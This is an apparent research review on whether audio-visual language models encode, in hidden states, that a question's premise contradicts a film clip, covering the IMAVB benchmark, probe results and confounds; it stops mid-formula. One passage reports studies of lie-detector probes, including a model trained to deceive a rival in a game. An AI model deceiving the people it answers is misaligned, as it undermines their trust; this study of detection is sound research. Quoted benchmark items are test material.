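# Do audio-visual language models detect misleading inputs they fail to report? Evidence from probes of their hidden states

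## Audio-visual language models, hidden states and probes

An audio-visual language model takes video, sound and text as input and answers in text. Many papers call such models "omnimodal". When a user asks one about a film clip, the question itself may contain a mistake about the clip. Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built IMAVB, a benchmark of movie scenes, to test how models respond to such questions. They print one item in full in *Senses Wide Shut*. In the scene, a man in a dark suit faces a younger man in a maroon polo shirt, and a woman in a red dress stands in the doorway. The question asks what colour the woman's dress is when the suited man faces the younger man "wearing a blue polo shirt". The options are four colours, an option E for an incorrect visual detail and an option F for an incorrect audio detail. The correct answer is E because the polo shirt is maroon, not blue.

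A question's premise is what it takes for granted about the video. A standard question has a true premise, and a misleading question is a copy with one detail of the premise made false, such as "maroon" changed to "blue". Seven of the eight open models in the study pick the correct rejection option on at most 16.2% of the misleading questions about the picture. Most of the time they answer as if the premise were true.

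The answer "red" could mean that the model failed to detect the wrong colour, or that it detected the wrong colour but this did not affect its answer. These two failures need different repairs. If the model loses the shirt's colour while processing the visual input, it needs better vision. If the conflict leaves a trace inside the model that has no effect on the answer, better vision will not help much. Nguyen and colleagues argue mainly for this second diagnosis, which they call a representation-action gap. A classifier can detect the mismatch from the model's internal state, but the model's answer does not reflect it.

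The question comes from work on text models. Azaria and Mitchell, Burns and colleagues, and Marks and Tegmark found that these models' internal states separate well-known true statements from false ones, according to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). With audio-visual models, anyone can check a claim against the film the model was given.

### From film to answer

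Most audio-visual language models add extra parts to the input side of a text language model. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) describe this design in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* A vision encoder cuts each frame into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. An audio encoder does the same with patches of a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. Small trained modules called adapters then map these vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model receives picture, sound and text as a single sequence of tokens. Each token is one position in the sequence and holds a piece of a word, a patch of a frame or a slice of sound.

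The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes one of the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested. The model's vision encoder has about 675 million parameters. The model splits a video with sound into two-second chunks and places each chunk's picture vectors before its audio vectors, with position codes that mark what happened at the same time. Each audio vector covers roughly 40 milliseconds, so a 140-second clip, the median length in IMAVB, yields about 3,500 audio vectors, plus the picture vectors. The question adds a few dozen tokens, and the only misleading part of the item is the word "blue".

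Qwen Team started from a finished text model and held its weights fixed while they trained the adapters and then the encoders. They then trained all the parts together on a further 800 billion tokens of image and video data, 300 billion of audio and 100 billion of video with sound, so video with sound made up a twelfth of these tokens. The newer model in Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) keeps the same layout, with a vision encoder, an audio encoder, interleaved inputs and a shared language model, but differs in details such as audio vectors of 160 milliseconds and timestamps written out as text. Both models also have a separate component for speech output, but the probing work on IMAVB concerns the part that produces text.

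Inside the language model, the sequence passes through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Selvakumar and colleagues write the update in two steps, which combine to

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l),

where h(l) is the token's hidden state after layer l, a(l) is what the attention step brings in from other tokens, and f(l) is the output of a small network that works on each token separately. Every layer thus adds to what was there before. A model called OLA, also in the IMAVB study, gives 29 such vectors for a single token, each with 3,584 numbers.

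Attention lets a token take in information only from itself and earlier tokens. The film comes before the question in the IMAVB prompts, so the film's hidden states cannot depend on the question. The model can compare "blue" with the maroon shirt only at the word "blue" or later. This is a good reason to look at the last token before the answer, which can take in information from the whole prompt.

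After its last layer, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by a large matrix to get a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. On a multiple-choice item, only the logits of the letters A to F matter. Suppose D ("red") has a logit of 9 and E has 7. The margin, the difference between them, is 2, which makes D about seven times as probable as E. A model that always outputs the most likely letter answers D, and the answer alone doesn't show whether E was a close second or far behind.

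### Reading a hidden state with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict a property of the input or the answer. The model itself stays unchanged. The usual choice is a linear probe, which in this case has the form

P(misleading | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b).

Here h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, b is a constant, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training means choosing w and b so that the probabilities fit a set of examples labelled 1 for misleading questions and 0 for standard ones. Nguyen and colleagues fit one such probe at every layer, using the last token's hidden state.

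A toy example with hidden states of only two numbers shows why a probe combines them. Suppose two standard questions give the states (1, 3) and (4, 6), and two misleading ones give (3, 1) and (6, 4). No threshold on the first number separates the two kinds, because the order from low to high is standard, misleading, standard, misleading. The second number alone fails in the same way, but the difference between the two numbers separates them. With w = (1, −1) and b = 0, the sum w·h + b is the first number minus the second, which is −2 for both standard questions and +2 for both misleading ones. The probe then gives probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88 that a question is misleading. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction a state lies.

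Probes are commonly scored by accuracy or AUC. Accuracy is the share of cases on the right side of a threshold, usually 0.5. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random misleading question above a random standard one; 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the order is exactly reversed. If the toy example gains a third misleading question at (1, 4), which the probe scores 0.05, accuracy is four out of five. The probe orders four of the six pairs of one misleading and one standard question correctly, so the AUC is 0.67. The two measures can also differ when one class is larger. If two thirds of the questions are standard, a probe that labels everything standard has 67% accuracy and an AUC of 0.5.

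IMAVB has 2,000 questions, and a hidden state in OLA has 3,584 numbers. With more numbers than examples, some w will almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. The toy example doesn't show this problem. A probe's accuracy is therefore informative only on examples outside its training set. Nguyen and colleagues keep all four questions about a clip on the same side of the split between training and test, so the probe can't score higher by recognizing a clip from training.

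Even a probe that does well on fresh clips shows only that a weighted sum can extract the information from the hidden state. The researchers chose the labels and fitted w to predict them, so the model's later layers may not use the same direction. For example, Cho and Park (2026) found in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* that pushing hidden states along directions that predicted a certain kind of error changed the models' answers no more than pushing them along random directions did.

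### Three kinds of misleading input

The word "misleading" covers several set-ups in this literature, and results from one do not carry over to another without argument.

IMAVB's misleading inputs contain a false premise in the text. Only the wording of the question changes, and the film stays the same. The false detail can concern sound as well as picture. Another question about the same scene, for example, asks what the suited man says while "a loud drumbeat swells", when a delicate string melody is playing. The user's claim conflicts with the evidence in the clip, and a good answer rejects the claim.

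When a video's soundtrack contradicts its picture, the two inputs are in cross-modal conflict, but neither is a false claim. The model should therefore report both rather than reject the question. Selvakumar and colleagues took videos with known captions, replaced the original sound with sound from elsewhere, and asked models to describe what they see and hear. In one example of failure, a street scene shows a car and a woman with a dog, all silent, while an ambulance siren sounds from out of view. The model describes an engine and barking, and leaves out the siren.

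Cho and Park present the same item once as an image and once as audio, with identical answer options, and record whether the model's two answers differ. If they do, at least one answer is wrong, even though there may be nothing wrong with the input. The model never receives both versions together, so no single input contains a conflict that it could detect. An experimenter who swaps "maroon" for "blue" knows the label before running the model, whereas disagreement can be labelled only after both runs. Harder items may produce more disagreement, so a probe for disagreement may be picking up difficulty.

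### Four properties a probe might track

Suppose a model answers "red" to the question about the blue polo shirt, and a probe on its hidden state gives a high score. The meaning of that score depends on which property the probe tracks, and there are at least four possibilities.

Truth probes in text models predict whether a statement about the world is true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) fits a linear probe to the hidden state of the final token in sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", which is true regardless of any video shown with it.

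Other probes predict whether the model's own answer is correct. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trains on free-form answers that the model itself produced, and balances the labels so that the answer alone does not reveal whether it is correct. Even then, correctness tends to correlate with the model's own judgement of its answer, and *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) examines cases where the two conflict. Correctness can also differ from truth. In the polo shirt item, the woman's dress is red, so the content of the answer is true, but the benchmark counts it as an error because the expected choice is E.

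The IMAVB probes target a third property, whether a premise matches the video and sound. The premise is a claim made by the user rather than the model, and its truth depends on the clip. For example, "The younger man wears a blue polo shirt" could be true of a different film. A mismatch signal is information in the hidden states that predicts whether the premise contradicts the video or sound.

The last candidate is an intention to mislead. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. For language models, they judge this by comparing the statement with what the default assistant consistently answers when it has no incentive to lie. Some detectors target deception more broadly. The answer "red" fits neither lying nor deception well, because it says nothing false about the dress, though it leaves a false premise uncorrected, and nothing in the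 IMAVB prompt gives a model a reason to deceive. A mismatch signal that doesn't affect the answer is compatible with deception but is very weak evidence of it.

A probe may track a different property from the one its label names. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be tracking either. On rival cases, in a model that had learned to deceive every time, such a probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the answer the task calls for. A probe trained on both kinds of case reached 1.000 for the truth on the same hidden states, so they still contained the information despite the first probe's low score.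 The second probe may be reading a stored copy of the input, since the prompt states the bit outright.

Von Klinski and colleagues found similar confusions in probes from earlier work. In one test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the candidate answers are "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. A probe trained on simple true and false statements in a chat format had an AUC of 0.105 on such items in Llama 3.3 70B, meaning that it usually ranked wrong answers that followed the instruction above right answers that broke it.

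IMAVB also has confounds. A misleading premise always comes with E or F as the expected answer, and most of the models rarely choose those letters, so it nearly always comes with a wrong answer too. Some false premises are also implausible in themselves. One describes synthesised electronic music as reminiscent of a 1950s jazz club, which a reader could doubt without hearing the music. Nguyen and colleagues accept that part of their signal could reflect such general implausibility. For future work, they propose altering a detail that the question does not target and checking that the probe's output stays the same.

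## How models answer when a question contradicts the video

IMAVB contains 500 film clips, 20.7 hours in total, and asks four questions about each, for 2,000 questions. The clips last 60 to 300 seconds and keep their original picture and sound. Two of the four questions ask about something visible and two about something audible. Each pair has one standard question with a true premise and one misleading question with a false premise. Nguyen and colleagues chose films because filmmakers plan picture and sound together, and a viewer normally needs both to follow a scene. Options E and F appear with every question, including those with true premises, so a model can always report a conflict.

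### Writing and checking the questions

Language models wrote nearly all of the material. Nguyen and colleagues cut each clip into ten-second segments and collected three descriptions of each segment. GPT-4o described ten frames without sound, a captioning version of Qwen3-Omni described the sound without the picture, and another version of Qwen3-Omni described both together. Another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, merged the descriptions and joined the segments into one narrative with timestamps. Nguyen and colleagues instructed it to give the most weight to the combined description and the least to the sound-only description when the descriptions disagreed.

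The same model then used the narrative to write the four questions. When it made a misleading copy of a question, it had to keep the words after the premise unchanged. The false details cover nine visual categories, such as a person's position or clothing, and nine audio categories, such as the speaker or the background music.

The researchers watched every clip with sound and checked all 2,000 questions. They flagged 198, decided on a second look that 133 of the flags were mistaken, and rewrote 63 questions. They then rated all 1,000 false premises as false. The check was careful, although the raters had built the benchmark themselves. It doesn't show whether a sensible viewer would reject the premise by choosing E. Someone who notices that the polo shirt is maroon may still answer "red", because it's obvious which scene the question is about. Nguyen and colleagues accept that rejection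 is not the only acceptable response to a false premise, so their results from prompts that ask about the premise directly are important.

The audio premises also tend to be abstract, because the captioning model ran without instructions and often described sounds in general terms such as musical style. A claim that music resembles a late-1980s video game is harder to check than a claim that a hard hat is yellow, so some of the difference between picture and sound scores may come from the wording. In addition, not every misleading premise simply replaces one detail with another. In one printed item, the standard premise is only that Heidi tells Billy to stop eating, and the misleading version adds "in a loud and angry tone". This makes the false premise longer than the true one, and a text-only classifier could use that difference to tell them apart.

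### Scores with the basic prompt

Each model received the whole soundtrack and 50 frames spread evenly over the clip, or one frame every 2.8 seconds for a clip of median length. It answered with one letter. The eight open models date from 2024 and 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, is the only closed model in the study.

The detection rate is the share of misleading questions on which a model chooses the correct rejection option, E for a false visual detail and F for a false audio detail. Nguyen and colleagues combine it with accuracy on standard questions into a balanced accuracy:

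balanced accuracy = ½ × [(S_v + S_a)/2 + (M_v + M_a)/2]

Here S is accuracy on standard questions, M is the detection rate, and the subscripts stand for vision and audio. Because each group has 500 questions, the score equals overall accuracy. A model that answers every standard question correctly and never rejects a premise scores 50%. One that always answers E scores 25%, and one that picks letters at random scores about 17%.

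| Model | Standard, vision (%) | Detection, vision (%) | Standard, audio (%) | Detection, audio (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLA | 71.0 | 6.8 | 71.6 | 0.0 | 37.4 |
| OmniVinci | 75.4 | 6.6 | 71.4 | 0.0 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4 | 16.0 | 69.0 | 0.6 | 37.5 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 56.6 | 9.0 | 54.2 | 6.6 | 31.6 |
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 74.8 | 9.0 | 69.0 | 0.0 | 38.2 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 66.0 | 13.8 | 66.8 | 0.6 | 36.8 |
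| Video-SALMONN-2 | 69.8 | 16.2 | 66.6 | 0.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6 | 72.8 | 46.6 | 23.6 | 45.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 94.0 | 53.8 | 48.6 | 61.6 |

The first seven models answer between 54.2% and 75.4% of standard questions correctly. They correctly reject at most 16.2% of false visual premises and 6.6% of false audio premises, and four of them reject no false audio premises at all. Random guessing among the six options would find the correct rejection option 16.7% of the time, more often than any of the seven models does for either kind of premise. The low rates reflect a strong preference for the content options A to D, and alone they are weak evidence of whether a model detected the conflict.

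Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Pro make the opposite error, choosing E or F for many premises that are true. Gemini rejects 94.0% of the false visual premises but answers only about half of the standard questions correctly, well below OmniVinci's 75.4% on vision. Gemini still has the highest balanced accuracy, so its extra rejections are far from random, but its detection rate alone greatly overstates its reliability.

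Both models also detect far fewer false audio details than visual ones. Gemini detects 58.3% of false claims about tone of voice and 27.6% of those about background music, while Qwen3-Omni detects 13.9% and 34.5%. These categories contain only 36 and 29 questions, so the figures don't establish that either kind of sound is easier to check.

### Warnings, reasoning and true-or-false questions

Nguyen and colleagues also ran the eight open models on six changed versions of the basic prompt, for seven variants in all. One adds a warning that the premise may be incorrect, and another adds an instruction to reason step by step before answering. Two replace the six options with a TRUE or FALSE question about whether the description in the premise is accurate, and one of these also requires a short explanation. The last two keep the basic prompt but trim the clip, one to the ten seconds that contain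 the answer and the other to those ten seconds plus a margin.

The next table shows how differently the prompts can work, using three models' results on the visual questions. Each cell gives accuracy on standard questions, then the detection rate. In the true-or-false rows, these are the share of true premises accepted and the share of false premises rejected.

| Prompt | OLA (%) | OmniVinci (%) | Qwen2.5-Omni (%) |
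|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 71.0 / 6.8 | 75.4 / 6.6 | 64.4 / 16.0 |
| Warning | 68.4 / 10.6 | 76.2 / 13.8 | 58.4 / 40.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 65.4 / 26.0 | 72.0 / 5.8 | 9.4 / 39.4 |
| True or false | 74.0 / 34.8 | 76.6 / 32.0 | 95.4 / 5.8 |
| True or false, with explanation | 60.0 / 46.0 | 22.4 / 86.8 | 17.6 / 92.2 |
| Trimmed clip | 73.8 / 7.2 | 78.6 / 10.2 | 71.8 / 20.8 |
| Trimmed clip with margin | 72.2 / 6.6 | 77.4 / 7.0 | 66.8 / 20.0 |

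Qwen2.5-Omni accepts nearly every premise in the plain true-or-false format. When the prompt also asks for an explanation, the model rejects nearly every premise, including 82.4% of the true ones, so its 92.2% detection rate overstates its ability to identify false premises. OmniVinci changes in the same way.

The sum of the two percentages separates such a change of default from real discrimination. In a true-or-false format, they add up to 100 for any model whose answers do not depend on whether the premise is true, however strongly it favours one answer. Only the excess over 100 shows that a model distinguishes true premises from false ones. On visual premises in the plain format, this excess is 21.2 points for Qwen3-Omni, between 1.2 and 8.8 for six other models, and 0.2 for MiniCPM-o 2.6. On audio premises, it is 11.2 points for Qwen3-Omni and at most 6.2 for every other model.

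Most models barely separate true premises from false ones, even when the true-or-false prompt gives them nothing else to judge. Their low detection rates therefore cannot be explained only by models ignoring a wrong detail to answer the intended question, as a sensible viewer might ignore the wrong shirt colour and answer "red". The results do not identify the cause, which could be poor vision or a default answer so strong that it hides some ability to tell the premises apart.

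The warning substantially improved detection in two models, although Nguyen and colleagues' description of the gap as "prompt-resistant" is fair for the others. Qwen2.5-Omni's visual detection rate rose by 24.8 points, but its audio detection rate stayed at 1.0% and it lost 6 points on standard visual questions. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 went from 13.8% to 28.0% on false visual premises and from 0.6% to 19.0% on false audio ones, and lost about 4 points on standard questions. The other six models gained at most 7.2 points on vision.

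Prompting for step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect. OLA detected more false premises with a modest drop in accuracy on standard questions, OmniVinci hardly changed, and Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on standard visual questions fell to 9.4%. The printed prompt also includes instructions to compare the premise with the clip and to choose E or F if something is wrong, so these results can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the warning. No open model reached a balanced accuracy of 50% under any of the six-option prompts. Qwen3-Omni came closest, with 49.7% on trimmed clips.

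A model's explanations could in principle show whether its rejections are based on the clip. Nguyen and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B judge all 16,000 explanations from the true-or-false format. MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave a correct verdict with a wrong explanation in 33.2% of cases, against 1.9% for Qwen3-Omni. The researchers take this as only partial evidence that Qwen3-Omni's rejections are based on the video and audio, because the judge comes from the same model family as Qwen3-Omni.

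Even that may overstate how well Qwen3-Omni does. Half of the premises are true, and its verdicts were correct in only 55.2% of cases, little better than chance. It called most true premises false as well. The judge was told to accept an explanation of a false premise if the model recognised that the description was inaccurate, even if it didn't identify the exact error. A model that denies nearly everything can therefore pass on most false premises without having found the wrong detail.

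### Option order, clip length and competing inputs

The basic prompt always lists the rejection options, E and F, last, so Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with three random orders of the options per question. The seven models that rarely reject stayed below the guessing rate of 16.7% on both kinds of false premise, although Video-SALMONN-2 rose from 0% to 15.9% on audio. Qwen3-Omni's visual detection rate fell from 72.8% to 43.5%, while its accuracy on standard visual questions rose from 40.6% to 52.6%. Much of its apparent ability to detect false premises therefore depended on the position of the rejection options. Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate fell only slightly, from 94.0% to 91.9%.

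Accuracy on standard visual questions falls from 75.6% in clips of up to 100 seconds to 65.0% in clips of more than 180 seconds, while the visual detection rate stays between 9.8% and 11.6%. (Nguyen and colleagues label these as averages over all eight open models, but the numbers fit only the seven without Qwen3-Omni.) The detection rate is already too low to fall much further, so its stability is weak evidence that clip length doesn't affect detection.

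The trimmed clips provide a better test. When MiniCPM-o 2.6 received only the relevant ten seconds, its accuracy on standard visual questions rose from 56.6% to 77.2%, but its visual detection rate fell from 9.0% to 5.4%. The model evidently used the visual information better but still did not reject more false premises. Qwen2.5-Omni improved slightly on both measures.

Competition between sound and picture seems to explain a good part of Qwen3-Omni's trouble with sound, but little of the models' general failure to detect false premises. Without the picture, Qwen3-Omni's detection of false audio premises rose 14.4 percentage points from 23.6%. Without sound, Video-SALMONN-2, Qwen2.5-Omni and Baichuan-Omni-1.5 detected 5.4 to 6.4 points more of the false visual premises. MiniCPM-o 2.6 got worse in both cases, and the remaining changes were 2 points or less.

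### Direct questions about sound and picture

Before IMAVB, benchmarks mostly asked about conflicts directly. *AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 5,302 yes-or-no questions about 2,136 clips of around ten seconds, 1,030 of which have a soundtrack from a different video. Some questions ask whether something audible, such as a chirping bird, is also visible. Others ask whether something visible, such as a dog that is silent in the clip, is making a sound. A third type asks whether the sound and picture belong together. "Yes" is the correct answer to half the questions of each type.

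The six models in the main test were an early generation, and most scored near 50% or below. Video-LLaMA answered "yes" to practically everything, as Qwen2.5-Omni tends to do in IMAVB's plain true-or-false format. Some of the six had never trained on audio data, so their failures are weak evidence about current designs. A later group did much better. Video-LLaMA2 scored 75.2% on questions about what is visible and 74.2% on questions about what makes a sound. An early Gemini Flash scored 83.3% on the visual questions and 63.0% on the sound questions, and answered "yes" to 81.7% of the sound questions.

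These scores are higher than most in IMAVB's true-or-false format, but they come from easier tasks, such as deciding whether a dog appears in a ten-second clip rather than checking the colour of one man's shirt at one moment of a film scene. A model can also score well by ignoring an input. Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026), in *Don't Let the Video Speak*, note that their base model's high score on a test with misleading audio is partly due to its tendency to ignore audio altogether.

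Kim and colleagues then trained Video-LLaMA further, first on pairs of sounds and descriptions and then on 87,624 automatically generated questions and answers. Its accuracy rose from 50.1% to 83.9% on questions about visibility and from 50.2% to 77.3% on questions about sound, but only from 50.0% to 55.6% on questions about whether sound and picture belong together. This last type of question is the closest to IMAVB's task, because the model has to compare two inputs rather than report on one.

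### Conflicts that the prompt does not mention

In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a model an image, a sound and a text that all disagree, and ask an open question that favours none of them. An item might combine a picture of a cat, the bleating of a sheep and a sentence about a cow, with a question about the animal. They left out multiple-choice options because an option for reporting a conflict would push models towards choosing it. Since no input is more reliable than the others, they consider a response appropriate if it points out the conflict, lists all three inputs or declines to choose.

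Each of the 2,000 combinations comes in four forms. The image is either a photograph or a picture of a written sentence, and the sound is either a real recording or a spoken sentence. Piao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, MiniCPM-o 4.5, Gemma 4 E4B and Gemini 3 Flash. Another language model judged the responses, and its labels agreed with the researchers' own on 97.1% of a sample of 800.

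Answers that followed the image alone were the most common kind in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and input form, often making up more than 60% of responses. Answers that followed the sound alone usually made up less than 10%. Appropriate responses also made up less than 10% in most pairings. They were most frequent when the image and the sound both consisted of sentences, at 60.1% for Qwen2.5-Omni, 11.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.5% for Qwen3-Omni. Conflicts between statements seem easier for some models to report than conflicts between a photograph and a recording.

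This result complicates one explanation of the IMAVB failures, that models rely on text more than on what they see. In Tri-PvP, models usually follow the image when a text contradicts it, and even Qwen2.5-Omni does so when the image is a photograph. The difference may be that the text in Tri-PvP offers a rival answer to the question, while the words "blue polo shirt" in IMAVB do not answer a question about a dress. A model can therefore accept the false premise without the text overriding the picture, by taking the colour of the dress from the film, ignoring the shirt and choosing "red".

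The picture can mislead a model about the sound. In *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) took videos of falls, crashes and similar accidents and edited only the soundtrack. Their test, THUD, mutes the sound, replaces it with another video's or shifts it by about two seconds. It covers Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-Omni, which the IMAVB study also tested, as well as MiniCPM-o 4.5, Nemotron-3 Omni, Ming-Omni-2.0 and MiMo-V2.5. None of IMAVB, Tri-PvP and THUD includes the newer Qwen3.5-Omni.

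For the muted videos, the prompt was "Describe the audio you hear in this video." Gemini reported silence in 13.4% of cases and Qwen3-Omni in none. Ming-Omni-2.0 did best at 54.9%, and the other three stayed at or below 19.0%. Most responses described sounds that would have suited the picture. With the original soundtracks in place, Gemini scored 100% on the same prompt, so a test on unedited videos would not have revealed the problem.

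Scores on swapped soundtracks were also low, from 4.9% for MiniCPM-o 4.5 to 37.3% for Qwen3-Omni, but they are harder to interpret. The prompt asked models to describe what they saw and heard, and a language model judged whether the response pointed out a mismatch. The judge was told to count unclear answers as accepting the soundtrack. A model that correctly described both the picture and the wrong sound could therefore fail because it didn't mention the mismatch. These scores measure how often models point out a mismatch without being asked about one, and they may understate how well the models perceive the audio.

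The shifted videos came with a direct question about whether the sound and picture were synchronised. Qwen3-Omni called every unedited video synchronised and was right on only 1.4% of the shifted ones, so it gave the same answer to almost every video. Gemini was right on 46.5% of the shifted videos but only 54.9% of the unedited ones, another case where more detection came with more false alarms.

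Gemini's results also show how much the prompt matters. Gemini rejects 94.0% of false visual premises in IMAVB, where two of the six answer options mention a possible error, but it describes sounds in most silent videos when the prompt contains no hint of a problem. The prompt probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the first result concerns vision and the second concerns sound, and Gemini detects only 48.6% of IMAVB's false audio premises.

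Wen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-Omni to compare sound and picture, using ordinary supervised training followed by training on 10,000 pairs of responses, each with a better and a worse one. On a timing test with one unedited and two shifted copies of each video, its accuracy rose from 34.3% to 83.1%. Always answering "synchronised" would give about the same accuracy as the model had before training. On a separate collection of videos, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 56.4%, and scores on general video benchmarks hardly changed. Training on timing did little to help the model report muted and swapped soundtracks, and it reported them more often only after training on further examples of those conflicts.

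## Probes that separate correct from misleading questions

In IMAVB's true-or-false test, most of the open models accepted or rejected premises almost regardless of whether they were true. Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether the hidden states of the eight open models differed between true and false premises. They could not include Gemini because its interface gives no access to them.

### How the researchers trained the probes

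Nguyen and colleagues trained a linear probe, a logistic regression, on the last token's hidden states at every layer. They split the 500 clips into four groups of about 125, with each clip's questions in the same group. They trained on three groups and tested on the fourth, repeating this until every group had been the test group once.

This grouping does not stop a probe from using cues in the wording. If the word "blue" appears in false premises about many different films, a probe can learn that cue from one set of clips and apply it to another.

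Nguyen and colleagues report each model's accuracy at the layer with the highest mean score over the four test groups. Choosing the layer by the same test scores they report biases the result upwards. The bias is probably small because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, but some of the important margins discussed below are only a few points.

In most models, probes are most accurate near the middle of the stack, between layers 14 and 17 in six of the eight models and at layer 30 of 48 in Qwen3-Omni. Accuracy then declines by about 6 to 9 points by the final layer. A probe can therefore still read much of the difference between correct and misleading questions at the point where the model computes its answer. Some decline would be normal even in a model that used the information well, since the last layers prepare the next token and can drop whatever does not help predict it. In Baichuan-Omni-1.5,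 unlike the other models, accuracy peaks at layer 2.

### Three set-ups with different baselines

Nguyen and colleagues trained probes on three different comparisons, and the scores are easy to confuse. The main probes are separate for vision and audio. The vision probe must distinguish the 500 questions with a false visual premise from all 1,000 standard questions, including those about sound. Always guessing "standard" therefore scores 66.7% for either probe.

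The standard questions about sound also make the vision probe's task easier. None of the audio questions in this comparison is misleading, and whether a question is about something visible or audible can usually be told from its wording. A probe that recognised the audio questions could label all 500 correctly without checking any premise. If it also labelled 76% of the 1,000 visual questions correctly, it would be right on 1,260 of 1,500 questions, or 84.0%, the same as OLA's headline score.

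The within-modality probes avoid both problems. For vision, they compare the 500 false visual premises with the 500 true ones, so guessing scores 50%. The pooled probes combine vision and audio and compare 1,000 misleading questions with 1,000 standard ones, so guessing also scores 50%.

The table below gives results for all three. The within-modality scores were measured after residualisation, a procedure for removing information about the wording from the hidden states. The pooled scores come from a small neural network, not a logistic regression, that Nguyen and colleagues trained on 500 questions for a later experiment.

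| Model or baseline | Headline, vision (%) | Headline, audio (%) | Within-modality, residualised, vision (%) | Within-modality, residualised, audio (%) | Pooled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLA | 84.0 | 77.8 | 79.0 | 67.7 | 71.9 |
| OmniVinci | 84.4 | 78.8 | 78.9 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 86.0 | 75.6 | 77.7 | 67.0 | 70.2 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 83.2 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 69.5 | 71.6 |
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 84.4 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 65.6 | 71.7 |
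| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 83.5 | 77.1 | 80.7 | 65.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 76.5 | 64.9 | 79.8 | 65.0 | 72.3 |
| Guessing | 66.7 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Word frequencies | – | – | 73.4 | 71.4 | – |
| Sentence embeddings | – | – | 66.8 | 57.3 | – |

Qwen3-Omni's results show why scores from the two set-ups cannot be compared directly. Its audio scores are almost identical, but 64.9% is worse than guessing in the headline comparison and 65.0% is well above guessing in the balanced one. Its vision score seems to rise from 76.5% to 79.8% after residualisation, although removing information should not help. These two scores also come from different set-ups, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of residualisation.

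Nguyen and colleagues report the headline and residualised scores side by side in their main results, so readers may subtract one from the other. Residualisation lowers OLA's audio score by only 1 to 4 points when measured within the balanced set-up, but subtracting the two reported scores gives a loss of 10 points. Their summary that probes recover the misleading premise "at up to 86%" also uses the headline scale, and it leaves out Baichuan-Omni-1.5. That 86% is 19 points above the headline baseline, not the 36 points it would be above a baseline of 50%.

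### What the wording reveals

The last two rows of the table show classifiers that receive only the text of the question. One uses TF-IDF, which represents a question by how often each word appears in it and gives rare words more weight. The other uses sentence-BERT, a small language model that turns a question into a list of 384 numbers. Both rows evidently belong to the balanced comparison, since the sentence-BERT score of 57.3% on audio would otherwise be far worse than guessing.

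A text classifier that never receives the film correctly classifies 73.4% of the visual questions, so false premises must differ in wording from true ones. In all three visual swaps that Nguyen and colleagues print, an object becomes blue: a maroon polo shirt, a yellow hard hat and a brown suit jacket. The example in the instructions for the question-writing model also turns a red jacket blue. Three items out of 500 are weak evidence, but if the model tended to use common colours for false details, the word "blue" would be a good predictor of a false premise.

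The word-frequency text classifier also outperforms all eight models when they are prompted directly. The best of them, Qwen3-Omni, judges 60.6% of the visual premises correctly in the plain true-or-false format. The classifier has no more information about the films than the models do, but it was trained on hundreds of labelled IMAVB questions and they were not. The probes were also trained on labelled questions, which explains part of the gap between a probe's score and the model's answers. Only the rest of the gap can be evidence of information that the model encodes but does not use.

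### Removing the wording from the hidden states

Residualisation is meant to find out how much of the mismatch signal remains once the wording is gone. For every question, Nguyen and colleagues computed the sentence-BERT embedding t. On the training clips, they then fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, that predicts this embedding from the hidden state h:

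t ≈ Wh

For OLA, the matrix W has 384 rows and 3,584 columns. A singular value decomposition, W = USVᵀ, finds the perpendicular directions in hidden-state space that the regression uses. The matrix V_k holds those directions as columns, leaving out any whose singular value is less than a hundred-thousandth of the largest. The residual state is

h_res = h − V_k V_kᵀ h.

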